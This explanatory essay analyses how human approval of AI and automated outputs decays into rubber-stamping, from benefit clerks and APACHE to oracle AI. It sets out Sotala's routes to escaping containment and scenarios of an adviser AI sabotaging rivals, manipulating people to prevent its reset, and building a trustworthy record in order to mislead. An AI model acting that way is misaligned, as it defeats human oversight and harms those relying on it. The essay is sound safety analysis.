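# Why human-in-the-loop oversight was expected to decay into rubber-stamping

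## What a human in the loop is supposed to do

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before its output takes effect. In a housing-benefit office, for example, a program processes each application and proposes to grant it or turn it down. The proposal appears on a clerk's screen, and no letter goes out until she presses "approve". She can also reject the proposal and decide the case differently. Hospitals, armies and software firms use the same arrangement, and the person in the clerk's position is generally called a reviewer.

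In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list some of the hopes placed in human reviewers, including that they will bring in ethical considerations and social norms, that they will judge unusual cases better, and that person and program together will decide better than either would alone. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They also point out that an organisation often installs a system because it expects the system to outdo its human experts, and then appoints those same experts to check it.

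*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. The military usage gives the clearest contrasts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by how much a person is involved. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without anyone's involvement. In the benefit office, a clerk on the loop would watch the letters go out and could stop one, while a clerk out of the loop would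 not be involved.

These labels describe who has to act, but not whether that person has time to think. A driver in a partly self-driving car is on the loop, yet *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites studies in which drivers took about ten seconds to regain basic control and thirty to forty to regain adequate control. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence has its operator in the loop, since it recommends a response and waits for the command to fire. But the operator has to decide almost at once or the interceptor is useless. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person might as well be absent.

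### What approval has to include

An approval controls something only if it could have come out as a refusal. Sterz and colleagues offer a definition of what that takes. A person oversees a system effectively, they argue, if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough to see a risk and to know what would avert it;
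- self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. For the clerk, they amount to fairly practical requirements.

The clerk needs the authority to refuse, and a "refuse" button doesn't prove she has it. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, for example because a stop button is broken or because nobody in the workplace takes account of what the person does. If a supervisor routinely reinstates proposals the clerk has refused, her button is a pseudo-option.

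She needs time to open the file, read it and form a view. Wagner puts time first among seven criteria for recognising "quasi-automation", a process that is automatic except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. She also needs to understand the rules on housing benefit and how the program goes wrong. Knowing how colleagues go wrong helps less than one might think. Wagner notes of self-driving cars that machines make different errors from people, and that people find these errors very hard to predict.

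The clerk also needs evidence that does not come from the program, in this case the payslips and the tenancy agreement. If she sees only a computed summary of the application, any figure the program has misread will be wrong in the summary too, and the summary will agree with the proposal. If she reads the proposal first, it anchors her judgment and draws her attention to the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to partly counter this, though people accept such a system less readily.

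Finally, refusing must be no harder for the reviewer than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written report, a reviewer who doubts that she could justify an override may let the output stand. Sterz and colleagues suggest that this is likely but have no measurements of it. They also think that having to account for one's decisions can sharpen attention. The problem is probably the imbalance, and asking for reasons for a sample of approvals as well would remove much of it.

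Oversight can fail because the job is badly designed, even when the overseer is conscientious. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, for example, the overseer lacks the self-control that oversight requires. For this reason, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to work design, reasoning that people who find the job motivating are more likely to bring the right intentions to it.

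The definition also affects who can be blamed, because in Sterz and colleagues' account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, a clerk with forty seconds per file is not responsible for an error that only a longer look would have revealed, though her employer and the courts may see it differently. Wagner treats heavy personal liability as a warning sign, since it suggests that the organisation keeps the person there to take the blame when the system fails.

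### Names for the ways it fails

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a check that could have led to refusal. A clerk who approves forty of a program's housing benefit proposals in a row without opening a file is rubber-stamping, even if all forty are right. The system then has de facto autonomy, which means that its outputs determine what happens although a person formally decides. In the clerk's case, the program alone determines who gets housing benefit.

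Wagner gives the example of border police officers who receive computed suggestions of which air passengers to search, based on booking records and social media data. In theory officers may ignore a suggestion, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow them all, partly because every search also tests the algorithm. Wagner also cites a figure from the European border agency Frontex that a guard has on average twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The claim about officers' behaviour is based on conversations with knowledgeable people, not on a count of how often officers ignore suggestions, so it is better taken as a plausible description than as a finding.

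Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation although available evidence contradicts it. For example, a clerk approves a refusal that the program proposed because of a high income, although the payslip in the file shows a low one. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the program raises no warning about a forged tenancy agreement, and the clerk does not check it. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds of error, missing dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert and acting on false alerts.

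Automation complacency means checking an automated system too rarely to notice its failures. For example, a clerk who used to open every file might now open one in fifty. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices.

Two rates help show whether a reviewer is doing anything. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches. The override rate is the share of all proposals that the reviewer changes or refuses. If the system makes 200 proposals and four are wrong, a reviewer who refuses exactly those four has a detection rate of 100% and an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who refuses four proposals at random has the same override rate but will on average catch only 2% of the errors. In general,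 if a share *p* of proposals are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those and overrides a share *f* of the correct ones, the override rate is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The override rate is much easier to collect than the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and people read a lot into it. Wagner holds that if the operator very rarely disagrees with the machine, the operator's agency is very probably insufficient. A low override rate is a reasonable warning sign, but a perfect reviewer of an excellent program would also have one. If one proposal in a thousand is wrong, a flawless clerk handling 200 a day would refuse about one a week. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing independently which outputs were wrong, for instance by planting errors or having a second person redo a sample from scratch.

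### How control moves without anyone moving it

A program can end up in charge without any manager deciding that it should be. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why, using a model that has nothing to do with computers. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and attributes the gap between them to differences in information.

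In the model a superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the options and recommends one. With probability *E* the superior has learned enough to pick her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. Otherwise she knows too little to choose. If the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability *e*, she does best to accept his recommendation, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how well his interests match hers. Her expected gain, before the cost of informing herself, is

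*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The second term covers the cases in which she rubber-stamps. There the subordinate has real authority, though no rule gives him any.

The clerk is in the superior's position. A proper check takes ten minutes and she works 420 minutes a day, so she can check every file if she gets 42 a day. If the office sends her 420, she can still properly check only 42, and *E* falls from 1 to 0.1. She approves the program's proposals on the other 378 without a proper check. Her formal powers haven't changed, and each of those approvals is reasonable on its own, because the program is usually right and she has no better information about the file. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and they say an overloaded superior "involuntarily" endorses many poor projects.

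The comparison has limits. Their subordinate has interests of his own, and much of their paper concerns the benefit of giving him latitude, which encourages him to look harder for good projects. A program needs no such encouragement. In their model, a subordinate who has learned nothing also prefers to admit it and recommends doing nothing. The clerk may lack this safeguard, because a program that produces a proposal for every file gives no such signal. Some designs do, such as the classifiers Sterz and colleagues describe, which offer a set of possible answers and leave the choice to a person whenever the set contains more than one.

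### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about reviewers has a precedent in the industrial control room. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what work is left for the operators of a process plant under automatic control. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Their main remaining tasks are to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

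People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more into account, no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the computer may have been installed because human judgement was not good enough.

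Taking over requires skill, which fades with disuse, and a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not have. The same could happen in the clerk's office. A clerk who has only ever approved proposals is less likely to notice a strange one than a predecessor who decided benefit cases by hand for ten years. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

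The loss of skill and the missing real-time check carry over to approval. The half-hour limit does not apply directly, because Bainbridge's operators watch a steady process, while the clerk has something to do every minute. Bainbridge also reports people who did not defer. At one plant the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. In a study Bainbridge quotes, operators let the computer assign most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is the opposite of what the arithmetic of the overloaded clerk would suggest.

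Mitchell and colleagues have since applied her reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves. Early writers on AI risk had already reached a similar conclusion about advanced systems that would only give advice. Both expect that as a system produces more outputs, works faster and appears more reliable, the people who must approve its outputs will stop checking them in any way that could lead to a refusal. The system will then in effect make the decisions, although nobody gave it the authority to do so.

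## The argument that advisory AI would end up deciding

The clearest early statement of the argument is a short passage in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ideas for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) under control that first came out as a report in 2013. Sotala and Yampolskiy use AGI to mean AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including unfamiliar ones. The passage is about oracle AI, a hypothetical advanced AI that only answers questions and leaves all action to people. They argue that an oracle would acquire authority even if nobody ever let it act.

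### Why an adviser looked safe

An AI that controls no bank account, factory or weapon can do harm only through people who act on its answers, and those people can decline to act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an oracle could be safe if it was "just a calculator", which computes what people ask and pursues no goals. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the idea, people would still make the final decisions. The first team to build such an oracle could also use it to become powerful enough to stop anyone from creating other AGIs.

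Yampolskiy had earlier proposed a more cautious version, in which people ask an AGI only "safe questions", meaning questions a person could answer without its help. For example, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first. She could in principle discover the better treatment herself, so Yampolskiy argues that the AGI only speeds her up and doesn't change the outcome.

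Suppose the researcher asks fifty such questions, tests both treatments each time and finds the oracle right each time. She then stops testing the treatment that the oracle ranks second. If the fifty-first answer is wrong, she no longer runs the test that would reveal it. The question is as safe as before by Yampolskiy's definition, because she could still check the answer in principle, but the oracle's answer now determines which treatment patients get.

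Sotala and Yampolskiy have other doubts about oracles. "Take no actions" may be surprisingly hard to define, and an oracle with goals could slant its answers. One that aimed to answer accurately might give advice that brought it more computing power, and one that aimed to answer as many questions as possible might manipulate people into asking easy ones. These worries do not apply to Karnofsky's calculator, which has no goals, but the argument about authority still applies because it depends on how people treat the answers.

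### How advice turns into orders

Sotala and Yampolskiy begin the passage headed "Oracles will become authorities" by claiming that people who are technically in the loop might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an oracle's answers. They do not discuss these quite different obstacles individually.

Reviewers lack time when answers come faster than anyone can examine them. They lack opportunity when they have nothing to check an answer against. For example, if an oracle advises a company to merge with a rival, nobody can try out the merger first. Reviewers lack motivation when checking brings them only extra work or trouble. They lack intelligence if, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested, an oracle chooses a plan that no human can comprehend. And a reviewer who lacks confidence may notice what looks like a mistake and conclude that she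 must be the one who is mistaken.

Any one of these gaps can be enough to make approval meaningless, but some are harder to close than others. An employer can give reviewers more time by hiring staff, and can reward people who find errors, but no amount of spending will make a reviewer understand a plan that is beyond human understanding. The gaps are therefore more worrying for a hypothetical AGI than for the software in a benefit office, where most of them result from choices that managers could reverse.

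Sotala and Yampolskiy support the claim with three examples. One comes from Friedman and Kahn, who warned in 1992 that APACHE, a system that advises doctors, might in effect dictate clinical decisions as the medical community came to trust it. The other two concern officials and soldiers.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, observes that modern bureaucrats often take refuge in procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody can identify a culprit. The "provably disinterested judgment" of an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, might be an even better refuge. Even if the system has an override, an official who uses it will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong, so she would much prefer to leave a difficult decision to the system.

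A small calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Let *q* be the official's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows a wrong recommendation she suffers blame *b*, and if she overrides a correct one she suffers blame *B*. Following then costs her *qb* on average and overriding costs her (1 − *q*)*B*, so overriding is better for her only if

*q* > *B*/(*B* + *b*).

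If both mistakes do the public equal harm, she ought to override whenever *q* is above one half. But if a wrong override brings her nine times as much blame as a wrong approval, she will protect herself by approving until she is 90% sure that the system is wrong. Even if she is neither lazy nor credulous and has read the whole file, she may approve a recommendation that she thinks is probably mistaken.

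But the incentive depends on the employer. If an organisation investigates wrong approvals as severely as wrong overrides, *b* equals *B* and the bias disappears. And if reviewers are there to take the blame, as Wagner warned, approving doesn't protect them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also claim less than Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey attributes to them. They describe a temptation that designers should consider, while the survey refers to dutifully following all of an AGI's recommendations.

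The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen noted that some robots try to locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's retelling, soldiers who have come to trust such a robot could be seen as carrying out its orders. Giving the robot its own gun would then only remove the formality of having a human pull the trigger.

This example depends on how much the soldiers trust the robot. A soldier who looks where it points can see whether there is a man with a rifle or a child at a window, and if he would hold his fire for the child, his role is more than a formality. His role is only a formality if he fires without looking or can see nothing but a dark opening. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not report how often soldiers held their fire, so the example shows what de facto autonomy would look like on a battlefield but not whether it has occurred.

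The passage cites no experiments, in its three examples or elsewhere, although *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* had reviewed a large body of laboratory work in 2010. Sotala returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018; Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024). The corresponding part of the chapter also cites no experiments, but it adds cases that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil documented in 2016. Employers had dismissed teachers whom a model classed as ineffective, and courts had given harsher sentences to offenders whom a model classed as likely to reoffend. In some cases people doubted the results and could even point to a likely reason for the error, but they still deferred to the model unless someone could show unambiguously that it was wrong.

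O'Neil's cases are better evidence than the sniper robot because they involve real decisions about real people. They also suggest that doubt alone may not be enough when the doubter bears the burden of proof, especially if the model is a trade secret. But a critic collected these cases to illustrate a problem, so they don't provide a measured override rate, which would show how often people reject such outputs.

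### A third route to autonomy

Critics often object that AI catastrophe scenarios require a long chain of unlikely events. An AI must escape from its makers, become powerful, avoid detection and so on, and if any link fails, so does the scenario. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), replies that there are several alternative chains. In one part of that series he considers the assurance that people will keep an AI "boxed", meaning that they will restrict what it can do, and describes three ways in which this could fail:

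- The AI escapes, by manipulating people or exploiting a weakness in the security.
- People release it, because they want profit or fear competitors, think confinement is wrong, feel sure that the AI is safe, or are desperate.
- The AI stays contained but ends up effectively in control, because people act on whatever it recommends.

The more routes there are, the less it helps to close one of them. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of occurring, to use invented figures, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The routes are probably not independent, since a company under competitive pressure has reason both to release an AI and to stop checking its advice. But Sotala's point still holds qualitatively unless the routes always occur together.

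Stronger containment does not block the third route, because the AI breaks no rules and people exercise their authority exactly as the procedure requires. The AI's good behaviour may even make the problem worse. Sotala adds to the 2013 passage that people would be particularly unlikely to verify advice once the AI had worked for a while and earned their trust. A long record without mistakes is the best available evidence that an adviser is safe, but it also gives busy people a reason to stop checking.

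*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala's summary of the later chapter, describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In a longer scenario, "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google follows a strategic adviser AI and grows steadily more powerful, taking increasingly questionable actions at the AI's suggestion. Eventually, hard-to-understand code written by the AI sabotages rival AI projects, until Google dominates the world.

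An oracle can answer a question with a program without breaking its restriction. Once the company runs that program, however, the AI's output is acting in the world, and the approval of the program has to provide all the protection that the ban on action was supposed to provide.

Despite this danger, Sotala and Yampolskiy count oracles among the most promising medium-term proposals and think that an oracle that remains one is safer than an AGI that acts freely. They deny that oracles solve the problem mainly because of the second route, in which an owner converts an oracle into a free-acting AGI. They think this would be fairly easy and that many owners would want to do it. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, already leaves no time for a person to approve each trade. The third route matters most for an owner who resists converting the oracle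 and therefore believes that keeping a human in the loop is enough.

### Earlier and later versions

The idea is much older than the oracle debate. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He argued that human criticism of machines, though possible in theory, may come too late to matter, because people take longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine takes to do it. In his example, a program runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

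The factory owner had a switch but lacked the information he needed to know that he should use it. Wiener compares this with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the body sends no reliable signals about its position. He also gives an example that fits advisory systems well. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thinks that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He suggests that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions, despite having no formal authority.

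The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected on different grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but that people ought not to give them such tasks, because even their correct decisions would rest on bases that no human being should accept. The philosopher James Moor found this too sweeping. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he argued that people should judge how well a computer decides case by case, on the evidence. But he also insisted that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control", and he worried that a computer's immediate users may accept its output too uncritically.

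A starker version reached a wide audience in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted in *Wired* a passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions simply because machine decisions would give better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make intelligently, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. In this account, people become dependent without anyone being careless, because each step is an improvement at the time.

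More recent work extends the argument from a single adviser to whole economies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes how competition could push companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI systems, with people gradually losing the ability to manage without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and argues that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and fight, and that need could disappear if AI systems take over these roles one by one. A careful reviewer in one office would do little to prevent this, because it would result from many separate choices.

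### The argument step by step

Sotala and Yampolskiy do not set out their reasoning formally, but with the conditions for catastrophe added it comes to roughly this:

1. As an AI adviser gives more answers, gives them faster and seems more reliable, the people who must approve its answers check fewer of them.
2. A person who approves an answer without checking it has no influence on what happens in that case.
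3. So in the unchecked cases the adviser's answers settle what happens, although a person formally decides.
4. This is catastrophic only if the adviser's errors are systematic, hidden or irreversible, or if its goals are bad.

Step 1 is a prediction about behaviour, so logic cannot establish it. It also combines causes that need not occur together. An oracle that answers ten questions a year about national strategy would not overwhelm anyone with volume or speed. If advisers of state stopped checking its answers, it would be because they could not follow the reasoning or did not dare to contradict it. With a program that processes claims, a person could understand each output, but there are far too many to check. We would therefore learn fairly little about the oracle from evidence that overloaded clerks stop checking.

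An organisation can also check a system without relying on the people who approve its outputs. Sotala and Yampolskiy report proposals by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom to mix questions with known answers into an AGI's work, and to give the same problem to several different AGIs and compare the results. Such tests can continue even after the approvers become careless. They are less useful if the system can recognise a test question or if all the AGIs share a fault.

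The second step needs a qualification, because a person can influence an outcome without knowing anything about it. A clerk who rejects a tenth of proposals at random changes what happens to those applicants, though she has no useful control over the results. People who question an oracle also choose what it works on, and that may matter more than approving its answer. A ministry that asks how to cut hospital spending has made a large decision before the oracle replies. The second step is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that someone who does not check an answer cannot make the outcome depend on whether the answer was right.

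Step 3 then follows for each unchecked answer, provided that nobody can intervene after approval. Often someone can, as when an applicant appeals against a refused benefit or a nurse queries a strange prescription. These later checks are most useful where the affected person can see the error and has the means to complain.

It is also somewhat misleading to say that "the system" decides when people chose the rule it applies. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer only identified the 20% with the least seniority. The managers made the decision and used the computer to avoid blame. When people approve the output of ordinary software without checking it, control tends to shift towards whoever wrote or configured the program. That description fits less well when the makers cannot predict the output. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point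 out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its individual moves, because they would have had to play as well as it did.

The final step in the argument is from a loss of control to a disaster. If a benefit program makes occasional mistakes in both directions, and appeals correct most of them, unchecked approval is regrettable but does limited harm. Sotala draws a similar distinction. He says the case for catastrophic risk needs one claim about capability, that an AI could do serious damage, and another about values, that it might act against human interests. His chapter deals only with the first. An adviser whose every recommendation people follow is powerful, but it takes a further argument to show that it would recommend something terrible.

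The conditions in step 4 also work best in combination. Suppose a reviewer opens a random share *c* of the outputs and catches a share *d* of the errors in those she opens. A wrong output then has a chance *cd* of being caught. Among *n* wrong outputs, if each has this chance independently, the probability that she catches at least one is

1 − (1 − *cd*)ⁿ.

If she opens only 5% of the files and catches 80% of the errors in them, *cd* is 4%. After a hundred errors, there is a 98% chance that she has found at least one. On average, 96 of the hundred will have gone through, but the office has a good chance of learning that something is wrong and correcting the program. Occasional checks are more likely to catch systematic errors than isolated ones, as long as a check can reveal them.

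If a check cannot reveal the errors, *d* is zero, and no amount of sampling helps. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage algorithm does not receive applicants' race but discriminates anyway, perhaps by using addresses. A reviewer could open every file and find a plausible reason for each rejection. The pattern would appear only in statistics on all applicants or, as in their example, in a test with matched applications. Sampling also fails when errors are irreversible, because the first one may be enough to cause disaster. Wiener imagined a machine that had learned war from games with badly chosen rules and then pursued a victory on points at the cost of national survival. A sufficiently capable adviser with bad goals could combine both problems by giving sound advice until the one occasion when unsound advice would be decisive.

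The argument is strongest for rare, high-stakes advice that people cannot evaluate, and much weaker for routine decisions whose results become visible. It supports the conclusion that if an advisory AI can make dangerous errors, requiring a human to approve its advice will not by itself make the AI safe.

### Objections

One objection is that deferring to a better judge is sensible. A patient usually follows a specialist's advice without repeating the tests, and people don't call that a loss of control. The best example comes from Moor, who rejects the maxim that computers should never make decisions which humans cannot override, even though he calls it the most reasonable of the maxims he examines. He argues that if computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a persuasive case for removing the override.

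Moor assumes in his example, however, that somebody has compared the accident figures. He says that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless people have rigorously tested the computer's competence. He thinks a record of successes is enough when standards are clear, as in picking winning horses. Testing is harder when standards are fuzzy, as in choosing a career, because people disagree about which decisions were correct and have to examine the justifications as well. MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections, could explain its reasoning to a physician. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, which was promising but did not justify ignoring the explanations.

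The objection shows that rubber-stamping is not always a mistake, but it doesn't support the claim that the human approver keeps the arrangement safe. If people defer because the system is better than they are, their safety depends on the system and on whoever tested it. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that oracles must be explicitly designed not to give advice that goes against human values. A good track record may be weak evidence that an adviser's goals are good, since an adviser with bad goals could have excellent reasons to build such a record.

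A more modest defence of human approval is that even a rarely used veto stops blatant errors. Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race*, an article about Wallach's campaign against autonomous weapons, gives the example of a drone operator who refuses to strike a site near a funeral after judging that too many civilians would die. The operator doesn't need to understand the targeting software to do this. Such a veto may be worth keeping even if the operator uses it once in a thousand strikes.

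This seems right, but the veto works only where an error is visible at a glance, the reviewer has time to look, and refusing does not endanger her career. According to Yale Scientific, Wallach doubts that people could keep up with faster autonomous weapons even where they have the right to intervene, and the same doubt applies to an approver who gets only a few seconds. O'Neil's cases also include people who suspected an error and still gave way. Most importantly, most of the catastrophic errors in step 4 are not visible at a glance. Someone who would refuse an order to bomb a funeral might well approve a plausible merger or unreadable code.

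A third reply is that delegated authority can be taken back. The humans in these scenarios never formally give up their authority, so a company that regrets following its adviser can stop at the next board meeting. Organisations do replace software and dismiss human advisers who had seemed indispensable.

People can take authority back from an AI only if someone notices the problem, there is another way to do the work, and the person who wants to stop has the power to insist. Reliance can erode all three conditions. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that as AGIs make more decisions, replacing them would become harder, even if they were no longer subservient, and that people might become unable to reset or modify an AGI they had grown to rely on. They also cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who warned that a superhuman machine might manipulate people to prevent a reset. Ordinary dependence can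 be an obstacle even when the machine does nothing to stay in use. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who could do a task by hand cannot switch off the program and carry on as before, even if it has a clear legal right to switch it off.

This problem is more serious at larger scales. A benefit office can keep a few experienced clerks deciding cases without the program, so that it can check the program's decisions and replace it if necessary. That would be much harder across an entire economy, particularly if any firm that returned to human decisions lost business to rivals that did not. Sotala's chapter adds that an AI in control of a powerful organisation may be protected from outsiders, who could not attack the organisation without enormous collateral damage. The right to take authority back is therefore most useful early on, when the adviser has a short record and people still know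 how to work without it, but that is also when they have the least reason to exercise that right.

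## APACHE: the intensive-care system expected to dictate treatment

Of the examples Sotala and Yampolskiy gave for their claim about oracles, only APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is a specific product with a long record. Intensive-care units have used versions of it since the 1980s. The warning that it might come to dictate clinical decisions dates from 1992, so there have been more than thirty years in which that could have happened.

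### What APACHE computes

APACHE reduces a patient's condition to a severity score and a probability of dying in hospital. The data come from admission and the first 24 hours in intensive care (Soares and Dongelmans, 2017, *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?*). Staff record the patient's age, chronic illnesses and routine measurements such as temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function.

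*Low Risk Monitoring in Neurocritical Care* lists four versions, from 1981, 1985, 1991 and 2006. The latest, APACHE IV, calculates the probability by logistic regression, as *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* explains. The general form of such a model is

*P*(death) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

The *x*s describe the patient, and the *b*s are weights that the developers estimated from the records of earlier patients. APACHE II, the 1985 version, drew on 5,815 patients from 13 US hospitals. A result of 0.8 means that about 80 of every 100 patients with similar data are expected to die, but it doesn't show which patients will live. *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine* points out that the formula also doesn't show why a patient is likely to die.

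Such a number could matter a great deal when doctors consider withdrawing treatment. A ventilator can keep alive a patient who has no prospect of recovery, and a doctor who proposes to switch it off has to be confident of the prognosis. In 1987 a US government report included a workshop summary on this problem from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Doctors' beliefs about which ventilated patients would do badly rested on limited anecdotal evidence from a few medical centres, and the summary suggested that APACHE II "may prove useful" for classifying how ill patients were.

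Two years later, *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) compared a computer's predictions with the judgements of staff in an intensive-care unit. Every day two clinicians and the nursing sisters judged whether each patient would die or the outcome was still unknown. The computer based its predictions on trends in daily APACHE II scores, corrected for organ failure.

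A computer that made no wrong predictions of death in such a comparison would give a doctor a respectable reason to defer to it, though a weaker one than it might seem. If a model has predicted *n* deaths and all *n* patients died, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After fifty correct predictions that is 6%, which is a lot if an error means that a patient who could have lived dies. According to a National Academies publication, researchers are unlikely ever to have a database large enough for statistical certainty about patients at very high risk, and the need to keep revising the models is a reason not to make life-or-death decisions on the latest version alone.

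Chang and colleagues could measure wrong predictions only because nobody acted on them. Suppose a model predicts that a hundred patients will die, and doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, though ten would have recovered with it. All hundred die, so the model appears to have been right every time, and the doctors cannot find out from these deaths that ten of the predictions were wrong.

### Friedman and Kahn's prediction

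Friedman and Kahn's 1992 paper on computer system design, *Human agency and responsible computing*, argues that doctors could come to defer to APACHE. They start by using it as a consultation aid. As the medical community trusts it more, acting on its recommendations automatically may become common practice. It then becomes increasingly difficult to challenge the "authority" of a recommendation. Eventually APACHE may in effect dictate clinical decisions, although doctors still formally make them.

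The step from habit to authority distinguishes this case from that of the overloaded benefit clerk, who approves proposals because she has no time to check them. A doctor in Friedman and Kahn's scenario might have plenty of time and a well-founded objection. But if everyone else on the ward treats the computed prognosis as settled, she has to explain why she knows better. The argument therefore applies to any system with a good reputation, even one that produces few outputs or produces them slowly.

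Rubber-stamping requires a recommendation to follow. APACHE produces a probability of death, which does not by itself imply any treatment. Before a risk of 85% can lead to switching off a ventilator, somebody has to choose a threshold, and somebody should also find out what the patient wants. In *Critical care computing*, Goodman (1996) discussed the potential uses and abuses of a "computational futility metric", an extension that would come closer to a recommendation. If a ward adopted such a metric with a fixed cut-off, staff could follow it automatically.

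Doctors might also welcome this. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that decision-support software can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She thinks the loss of accountability is worse when users see the interface as a legitimate authority. Withdrawing treatment is among the hardest decisions a doctor makes, so a computed answer could be a relief. However, Cummings is mainly concerned with military systems, and the moral buffer is a hypothesis that would need testing on doctors.

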